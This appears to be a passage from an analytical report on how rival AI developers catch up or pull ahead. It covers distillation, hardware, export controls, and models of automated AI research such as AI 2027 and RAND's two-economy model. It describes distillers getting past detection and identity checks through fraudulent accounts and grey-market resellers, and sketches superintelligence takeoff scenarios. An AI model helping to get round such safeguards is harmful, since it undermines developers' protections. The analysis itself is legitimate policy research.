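The claim about K3 is also doubtful. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a joke by Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. The joke slightly understates the time available, because Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June and restored access on 1 July after US export controls had interrupted it. But even five interrupted weeks would be enough only to influence the last stages of training. Anthropic's September report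 describes only one developer trying to distil Fable, Z.ai, which it says gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results.

China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, to begin fine-tuning its first model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. K2.5 is an open-weight model that anyone may learn from, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their outputs. American officials say that breaking this rule amounts to stealing intellectual property, but several of the experts Shen quotes pointed out that nobody holds copyright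 in a model's output.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects doubts that distillation is the main driver. In February Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Lambert judged this enough to improve the final stages of training noticeably, but considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. Later in the year, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argued that distillation was becoming less important. In Lambert's account, a teacher model's answers seed a new behaviour, and then a long process of filtering and trial and error produces most of the final ability.

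The September figures weaken part of this case. DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was 80 times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though some were not for training data, because Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant. The use of thousands of fraudulent accounts suggests that the companies considered the access useful.

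Chinese developers may distill rivals' models mainly because it is cheap. They could instead hire experts to write worked solutions, as American developers do at great expense. Paying for a rival's model is also a way around a shortage of chips. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower get the same results with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be at a disadvantage of more than three to one.

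*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger action against the practice, concedes that benchmark scores cannot separate gains due to Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation. Cutting off a developer's access and watching its next models would provide better evidence, but nobody has managed to do this. For now, Lambert's view seems closer to the truth than the security agencies'. R1-Zero showed that a model can learn to reason without a teacher model, and distillation can't explain the methods that Moonshot invented and published. But distillation probably does save followers time whenever the leader develops a new kind of ability.

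### Attempts to stop distillation

The main defence against distillation is to hide the model's reasoning, which is much more useful for training than the answer alone. OpenAI has shown only summaries since o1, and Google soon stopped displaying Gemini's full reasoning. Anthropic now summarises Claude's too. It has also built programs that detect suspicious patterns of requests, and it requires some users to prove their identity. The security agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make the stolen data less useful.

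Distillers have repeatedly found ways around such measures. Uren describes a grey market in which intermediaries sell Chinese customers access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below official prices. They fund the discounts partly by selling records of customers' conversations to AI developers. Students, programmers and hobbyists also use these services, so distillation is almost a by-product. Uren concludes that only an outright ban on access would work, but that would also stop everyone else from using the model.

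The newsletter Interconnected predicts that the setback would be temporary if the supply did end. Independent companies would suffer most, because Xiaomi, ByteDance and other large firms have plenty of data of their own.

### Shared suppliers

Nvidia sells the same chips to OpenAI, Meta, xAI and most of their competitors. TSMC makes those chips, as well as the ones that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced circuits. When any of these suppliers improves its product, several rival AI developers benefit at about the same time, so none of them can easily get a generation ahead in hardware.

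Cloud companies also let developers rent computers they could not afford to build, and some rent to direct competitors. Anthropic, for example, trains on Google's chips, and in 2026 it agreed to use computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok.

Open-weight developers can also reach customers through other companies. Demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of the launch. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*), but it does not give Moonshot the chips to train its next model.

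Data vendors such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay doctors, programmers and other experts to write tasks and solutions for AI training. A vendor that has learned what one laboratory needs can offer something similar to another. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale and hired its chief executive. Google and OpenAI cut back their work with Scale, but they could hire its competitors instead.

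ASML has no substitute and TSMC has hardly any, so an exclusive deal or government order involving either would do far more damage than one involving a supplier that rivals could replace. American export rules have kept the best chips from Chinese developers, at least officially, since 2022. Even without such a deal or order, a supplier with too few chips can favour the customer that pays most or the one it partly owns. Rivals that can buy from the same supplier may also buy very different amounts. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

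### Theft

Theft has played little visible part in keeping the race close, although a thief who copied a model's weights would avoid the whole cost of training it. The clearest case of a developer's weights leaking is LLaMA, which Meta had already given to many researchers. Methods are also a target. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working for Chinese firms.

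A successful theft might never become public, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. A stolen model would be quicker to use than the secrets Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project, if the thief had enough of the right computers. But it would start to go out of date immediately unless the thief could improve it.

### What would still work if the best models stayed private

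The evidence is strongest for publication, because in several cases outsiders rebuilt a system from a paper and the dates are known. Distillation comes second because it is well documented, but its effect is disputed. Staff certainly move in large numbers, but Anthropic is the only clear case in which a staff move closed a gap, and other causes contributed even there. Shared suppliers are almost certainly necessary for a close race, but nobody has measured how many months they take off a rival's lag.

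| Way of catching up | Best evidence | If the leader kept its best models private |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and proof that something works | OpenFold, ELF OpenGo and the reasoning models that followed o1 | Much weaker, unless staff or governments revealed what was possible |
| Distillation | Anthropic's exchange counts and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models | Would stop for those models, but continue with older ones |
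| Staff moves | Anthropic's founding and the 2025 retention figures | Largely unchanged, and more important |
| Shared suppliers | The same chips, factories and clouds serve most rivals | Unchanged at first, though the leader would have less revenue to spend |
| Theft | LLaMA's leak and the Ding case | More tempting, and the only way to get the model itself |

Anthropic has already provided a small test of the second row. It offers Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 only to selected customers, and has seen no attempts to distil them. Lambert thought in February that no leading company would risk withdrawing general access to its models, because selling that access is too important to the business. A company that did withdraw it would close off the two routes to catching up that have the best evidence. Its rivals would then depend mostly on hiring its staff and on doing their own research with chips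 from the same factories.

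## Compute or algorithms as the source of a lasting lead

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought a few crucial ideas might put a small team far ahead. Much of leading AI companies' advantage today is in hardware. A follower can pick up an idea from a paper, a new employee or a rival's product, often within months, but it has to buy or rent every chip. If an advantage in hardware lasts longer than one in ideas, a decisive lead is more likely to go to a rich company or country than to a brilliant small team.

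### How compute and efficiency combine

A model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. A developer that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's gets about the same result as one that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the efficiency of language-model training rose 2.83-fold a year between 2012 and 2023.

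Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and their methods are equally good. If the follower's efficiency triples every year while the leader's stays the same, the gap shrinks to 3.3-fold after one year and 1.1-fold after two, and closes after about 25 months (log 10 / log 3 = 2.1 years). If the leader's efficiency also triples every year, the gap stays tenfold. The follower still reaches the leader's original level after 25 months, but the leader is still ten times ahead by then.

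The compute used to train notable models is also growing, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a fourfold annual increase. Combined with threefold annual gains in efficiency, this makes effective compute grow twelvefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap in effective compute is a lag of only 11 months.

| Leader's yearly growth in effective compute | Follower's yearly growth | Gap after two years, starting from tenfold | Time to reach the leader's original level | Time to draw level |
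|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 1.1-fold | 25 months | 25 months |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 4.4-fold | 25 months | 68 months |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold | 25 months | Never |
| 12-fold | 12-fold | 10-fold | 11 months | Never |
| 12-fold | 6-fold | 40-fold | 15 months | Never |

These numbers roughly fit the record. Epoch AI describes many Chinese and open-model developers as having about a tenth of the leading companies' compute, which would put them 11 months behind. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. If distillation cut the compute they needed to a third, the remaining compute gap would put them about six months behind. These inputs are all uncertain, so the close match may be partly luck.

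### Three models with similar scores

Epoch AI's model table shows how much compute can vary between models of similar ability.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence in the compute figure | ECI score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 | 144.4–154.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
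| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |

The ranges overlap too much for the scores to rank the three models. By these estimates, GPT-5 used 11 times as much compute as K2.5, and Grok 4 used 86 times as much as K2.5. K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5, but if efficiency triples each year, it should improve only 1.7-fold in that time, which leaves a factor of nearly seven between GPT-5 and K2.5 unexplained.

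Distillation, Moonshot's own improvements or training aimed at the tests could each account for some of it, and the estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong. Grok 4 is probably just wasteful, since Epoch AI thinks it was inefficient for its size. The comparison is good evidence that ten times the compute doesn't guarantee a better model, but it is weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7, before K2.5 appeared.

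### How much of the frontier compute explains

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to divide differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, among four causes: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, a fixed advantage for each developer, and factors specific to a single model. Ten times as much compute would typically raise a model's score from 50 percent to 69 percent. Shared progress over the period raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would.

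Researchers found that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, while developers' private methods mattered more for small, cheap models. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much, but Microsoft's efficiency did not put it at the frontier. Two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of 40, so a company with good private methods doesn't benefit equally from them every time.

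The 80 to 90 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. The calculation starts from Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already on sale and much stronger. It ends with GPT-4.5, for which the researchers used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Both choices exaggerate how much compute grew. The researchers got broadly similar results without the outside estimates, so compute probably explains most of the progress they measured. But they left out reasoning models, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

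### Methods that work better at larger scale

The 2.83-fold annual gain in efficiency compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design called the LSTM. This was less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the improvements overlap.

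Most of the missing progress seems to come from two changes that save more compute at larger scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, under which developers increase training data in step with model size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total from all the changes they counted.

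A new method that helps more at larger scale can widen a gap even if everyone knows about it. Suppose a new design multiplies effective compute by 10 at a follower's scale and by 20 at the leader's. If the leader has ten times the compute and both adopt the design, the gap in effective compute grows from tenfold to twentyfold. The transformer was public after 2017, but companies with many chips got more out of it. A small developer might also reject a good idea because it looks unimpressive in small tests.

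The threefold rate in the worked example may therefore overstate how fast a follower that can't increase its compute would catch up. Gundlach and colleagues think methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade at very small scales, or about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap would take almost eight years to close, even if the leader made no progress. This is an extreme case, because no serious competitor trains models that small.

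The estimate for the transformer is also an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The researchers did not test better training data themselves, and they did not cover the methods behind reasoning models. Those methods may depend less on scale, given how quickly DeepSeek reproduced them.

### Using compute to find better methods

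Advantages in compute and algorithms overlap, because developers use most of their research compute to develop and test ideas rather than for final training runs. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments of the same size, or the same number at ten times the scale.

The biggest advances of recent years, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. On this evidence, a shortage of chips makes it harder to find new methods as well as to use them. But a shortage can also make researchers more inventive. DeepSeek developed the group-average method of training reasoning models with far fewer chips than OpenAI had. Developers can more easily risk trying unusual ideas when their training runs are cheap.

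### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It measures this in equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia chip.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
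| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, which developed Grok. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, that difference equals about five months of growth. When companies are this close, other factors can easily matter more. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, and six months later its Claude Fable 5 took first place on the ECI. Google DeepMind had more compute than Anthropic, and its parent company owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its best model was eight points behind Anthropic's in August.

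OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown quickly since then. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that each company would have data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would put them about level.

The difference between the United States and China is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Together they owned a little over a million H100-equivalents, well below what OpenAI alone was using. These figures leave out smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI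 compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

American technology companies have also invested far more in AI infrastructure than Chinese ones. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* puts American investment since 2022 at more than $865 billion and Chinese investment at roughly $67 billion. Aberdeen warns that the Chinese total may be too low, because state-backed telecom companies and many smaller firms also build data centres. It also estimates that China has 10 percent of the world's AI compute, twice Epoch AI's estimate. Even at 10 percent, China would have only a seventh of the American share. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output.

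### Export controls

American export controls have changed which chips China uses. In 2025, after the United States tightened its rules and Nvidia's official sales paused, Huawei became the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed.

The effect on Chinese models is harder to see, because they have not fallen steadily further behind. One reason may be that Chinese developers found other ways to get chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2024. That many chips could help a few developers a great deal but could not make up a shortfall of millions.

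The United States began to close another of these routes on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department started requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese developers from using data centres there over the internet, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) adds that the rule concerns data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes.

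The next day Nvidia said it would stop selling its H200 chip in China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) notes that Nvidia still had permission to sell it there. Under an earlier arrangement, the chips had passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

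Commentators soon predicted that China would fall further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested the lag could reach nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, also gave nine months, up from a range of three to six months, and noted that the United States was acting against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time.

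Nine months is plausible, but the chip rules alone would probably take a while to have that effect, because the chips already in China will keep working. Suppose a Chinese developer starts with a tenth of the leader's effective compute, and the new rules cut its compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. If both developers also become three times as efficient each year, the Chinese developer's effective compute grows sixfold a year while the leader's grows twelvefold. The Chinese developer's lag would rise from 11 months to 14.5 after one year and 18 after two, so each year of controls would add a little over three months. Huawei could reduce the added lag by making more chips.

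### Aschenbrenner's forecast about secrets

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms. He thought that within a few years Western laboratories' advantage in algorithms might be "equivalent to a 10x (or even 100x) bigger cluster". He warned that China would steal the methods unless the laboratories became far more secure. He also expected closely guarded methods to open wide gaps between companies.

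An American advantage of that size in algorithms has not appeared in public models. K2.5 matched GPT-5 with less compute. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Alibaba released open-weight models within two weeks of each other, trained with almost the same compute. Epoch AI scored Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 145.8 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 140.8. The ranges for these scores overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away, but a tenfold American advantage should have been easier to see. The regression by Mertens and colleagues implies that OpenAI was only about 1.5 times as efficient as Alibaba, though the estimate for OpenAI is very imprecise.

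Aschenbrenner could reply that he predicted this, since he said the advantage would disappear without better security. But he expected theft to be the cause, whereas the known causes are mostly publication, distillation and Chinese developers' own research. His forecast is also hard to disprove while security stays loose, because it allows for either outcome.

He did better on the gaps between companies. The seven developers that were nearly level at the end of 2024 had spread far apart by August 2026. Google, Meta and xAI all had plenty of chips, so a lack of hardware doesn't explain why they fell behind. Better methods at OpenAI and Anthropic probably explain part of it, although better management or data could have had the same effect. But the secrets had not produced a single leader, since OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level at the top.

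Aschenbrenner's expectations about hardware look worse so far. He thought China had a clear path to matching or exceeding American compute, because it could already make adequate chips and had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. Over the next two years, China's share of the world's AI compute fell. He had expected the United States to lead in algorithms and China to catch up in hardware, and roughly the opposite has happened.

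### Whether a hardware lead can last

A hardware lead can reinforce itself, because revenue from good models pays for more chips. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

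The two leaders could not keep quadrupling their compute for long. Once they were using most of the world's chips, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. To sustain the quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even then, there would still be two leaders.

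Gains in efficiency also mean that no particular ability stays exclusive. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period that Mertens and colleagues studied. Whether this would end a decisive lead depends on whether the lead rests on reaching a fixed level of ability or on staying ahead of rivals. If any model above a certain level could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, the leader's advantage would last only until the rival reached that level. If the attacker's model had to be better than the defender's, a tenfold advantage in compute might remain useful for as long as it lasted.

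Companies can also erase a rival's hardware lead by renting. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic's 2026 deal with SpaceX, xAI's owner, costs up to $15 billion a year and covers part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. xAI had built one of the largest AI data centres in the world, and within a few years a competitor with more customers was using it. Chinese developers also relied on rented computers, in Malaysia and elsewhere, until the United States moved to cut off their access. Renting can quickly erase a hardware lead between two American companies, but Chinese developers can use it to catch up with American ones only as long as the American government allows it.

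## Whether automated AI research would widen a lead: the arguments and models

Every recorded lag between AI projects comes from a period when people directed most AI research. The leader would probably automate its research first, and a rival that stayed three months behind in time could then fall much further behind in ability. No developer has fully automated its research yet, so the evidence comes from a detailed scenario, estimates of how research effort turns into progress, and an economic model by RAND.

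### How much progress three months could cover

The best-known story of such a lead is *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the text that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenBrain's rivals are 3 to 9 months behind it, the leading Chinese company is about six months behind, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. These lags are assumptions, but they are close to those measured since, so the story doesn't depend on an unusually large head start.

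OpenBrain uses its best models for its own research. In early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027 a model called Agent-2 triples the pace, and OpenBrain decides not to release it.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated the speed-ups that would follow if training compute stopped growing. The last column below multiplies each speed-up by three months.

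| Stage | Date in the scenario | Speed-up over human researchers alone | Human research time covered by a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5-fold | 15 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25-fold | 6 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250-fold | 63 years |
| Superintelligence at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000-fold | 500 years |

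By these dates, a rival four months behind would have only just built its first superhuman AI researcher when OpenBrain reached superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates are that human researchers would need 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, and another 95 to reach full superintelligence.

The numbers in the table are much less certain than they look. The 80 percent range for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the forecast in December 2025 and assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation, but it predates most of the speed-ups that developers measured in 2026.

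The race in the scenario also stays close because China steals Agent-2. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that China was well behind before the theft and a few months behind after it. If security were better than OpenBrain's, the lead would probably be larger than the one in the story. In the ending where the race continues, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal in 2028, so a lead of a few months during an intelligence explosion does not let one side dictate terms to the other.

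### When software progress would speed itself up

Whether a lead widens depends heavily on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) studied this for software alone, holding the number of chips fixed. They estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. After that, better software would speed up research by letting the same chips run more AI researchers, but further progress would get harder as the easy discoveries ran out.

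In their toy example, one AI writes one research paper a month and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If every later doubling also takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the number of AIs in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

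Eth and Davidson summarise the balance in a number called *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In their examples, the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

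To turn these examples into leads, suppose a rival automates AI research 90 days after the leader, then follows the same path without learning anything from the leader.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Leader's advantage on day 90, when the rival automates | Leader's advantage on day 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 | The leader reached the limits of its hardware around day 81 | Depends on what the leader did first |

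The same 90-day lag produces a shrinking lead, a constant lead or a complete victory, depending on a number that nobody has measured for an automated laboratory. The last row corresponds to Bostrom's fast takeoff.

The most recent estimates fall between the extremes. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central values of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate from the averages behind these values that each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

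On those numbers, a leader three months ahead would have a 1.6-fold advantage in software when its rival automated its research. After about 17 months, the leader would have completed nine doublings and the rival just over five, giving the leader an advantage of about 15-fold. That is much larger than any current lead between top developers, but it would take over a year to build up, and in that time rivals could copy the leader's work, hire its staff or steal its software.

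The evidence for an *r* above 1 is suggestive at best. Two of the three 90 percent intervals that Chan and colleagues report extend well below 1, one to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which is partly why Eth and Davidson put their best guess at roughly 1 to 4. Both also co-wrote the newer paper, which has 22 authors, so the two papers are not independent.

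Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add another factor that matters a lot for leads, the distance to the limits of what software can do on a given set of chips. In an illustration from *AI 2027*, human researchers would hit diminishing returns and hard limits after 5 to 10 years, and AI working 100 times as fast would hit them after 18 to 37 days. A rival three months behind would reach the same limits three months later, so the leader would have about three months to use its lead before it mostly disappeared.

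### What could slow the leader down

AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues, citing an analysis by Whitfill and Wu, report that the limited data available suggest software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for final training runs by the same proportion.

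Developers might be able to use smaller experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, or stop a failing run early. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how AIs might achieve a 2,500-fold speed-up by choosing experiments 10 times as well, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment (10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500). The blog calls any one of these a remarkable achievement. A 10-fold speed-up seems far more plausible, and at that rate a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of research at human speed.

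OpenAI and Anthropic have similar amounts of compute, while Chinese developers have far less. If a shortage of chips for experiments limits research progress, automation would probably leave the top American companies close together and make it harder for Chinese developers to keep up.

Training also takes time, and large runs can last three months or more, about as long as the lag between the best closed and open models. A leader whose AI produced excellent ideas would still have to wait for its next model to finish training, unless it could keep improving the old one.

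Automated AI research would also not stay with one company, because several developers are pursuing it with similar models. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If one researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, this would equal the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Anthropic could run millions too. The leader would therefore have a huge automated workforce for a few months while its rivals had weaker ones, and then the rivals would have huge ones too.

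### Rivals could use the leader's AI

A follower might not need to repeat the leader's work. If AI does the research, a company that sells access to its best model is selling research labour to every customer, including competitors. For example, if a company uses each model to build the next and sells access to the third, a competitor could use that model to build a fourth without having paid to develop the first three.

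This would be a stronger form of distillation, in which the follower sets the leader's model to work on designs, experiments and code as well as copying its answers. The Chinese developers' use of fraudulent accounts suggests that terms of service would probably not prevent this. Under Lambert's assumptions about the length of an exchange, Alibaba's reported use of Claude would come to roughly 17 to 42 billion tokens a day. If the model were as capable as an expert AI researcher, and each researcher's daily work took 500,000 tokens, that would equal the work of about 30,000 to 80,000 people. The comparison is crude because not all the exchanges were research, but a rival could gain a lot from a small share of the leader's output.

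The leader could keep its best model inside the company, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, and sell an older model, a narrower one, or products that the best model had made. It could also limit how much any customer uses. All of these measures would protect the lead better than terms of service do, but none would stop someone from stealing the weights.

Keeping a model back costs money, however, and the cost depends on how far ahead the company is. A company with a three-month lead can delay a release by three months and still have a product as good as anyone's. If it waits six months, its customers can get something better elsewhere. It would then lose revenue it needs for chips, unless investors or a government made up the difference. Secrecy therefore costs more for a company trying to create a long lead than for one that already has it. The leader would save some computing power by serving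 fewer customers, but it would also learn less from how they used its models.

### RAND's model of two economies

RAND models these forces as a competition between two economies, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology quality (*x*), extent of AI use (*z*), hardware (*h*) and income (*y*). The gaps are natural logarithms, so a gap of 1 means the leader has 2.7 times as much and a gap of 4.6 means 100 times. The model assumes that AI can do everything human workers do, and it leaves out accidents and loss of control. Its three main equations give the yearly change in each gap.

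| Gap | Yearly change | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | φ + λx·*x* + β·min(*z*, *h*) | A temporary head start, plus the gap's effect on itself, plus what the leader learns from using AI more widely, as far as its hardware allows |
| Use of AI | ξ + ρ·*x* + λz·*z* − τ·max(0, *z* − *h*) | A temporary head start, plus the extra use that better technology makes possible, plus the gap's effect on itself, minus a penalty when hardware runs short |
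| Hardware | ψ + μ·*y* + λh·*h* | A temporary head start, plus the hardware that higher income pays for, plus the gap's effect on itself |

The most important number is λx, which determines whether the technology gap between the leader and the follower tends to shrink or grow. If λx is negative, ideas spread and the follower catches up, other things being equal. A value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster, so the gap widens at an increasing rate.

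For example, suppose the temporary head starts are over, β is 0.1, and all three gaps are 0.5, which means the leader has about 1.65 times as much of each quantity. If λx is 0.1, the technology gap grows by 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 in a year. If λx is −0.2, the gap changes by −0.10 + 0.05 = −0.05, so it shrinks.

A lead can also grow when λx is negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when β × ρ is greater than λx × λz, meaning that wider use and better technology reinforce each other faster than the two gaps fade. If both gaps fade at 0.2 a year, λx × λz is 0.04. The lead then grows if β and ρ are both 0.9, which gives a product of 0.81, but fades if both are 0.1, which gives 0.01. This kind of growth depends on customers using the best model, so keeping that model private would weaken it.

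### Where the self-reinforcement comes from

No historical technology gives a positive value for λx, so RAND based its upper limit on Eth and Davidson's work. A six-month doubling time is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year (0.69 / 0.5). RAND assumed that automation makes software progress four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. It also assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology in the economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after ideas have spread. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53, which RAND rounded down to 0.5.

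The limits depend heavily on the assumption that rivals fail to copy a quarter of a speed-up, and changing only that share gives very different results. RAND supports the other fraction with estimates of how much algorithms contribute to AI progress, but those estimates don't measure the share that rivals fail to copy.

| Share of the speed-up that stays with the leader | Upper limit on λx | Time for the technology gap to double at that limit, other terms aside |
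|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| 5% | 0.11 | 6.6 years |
| 25% | 0.53 | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.05 | 8 months |

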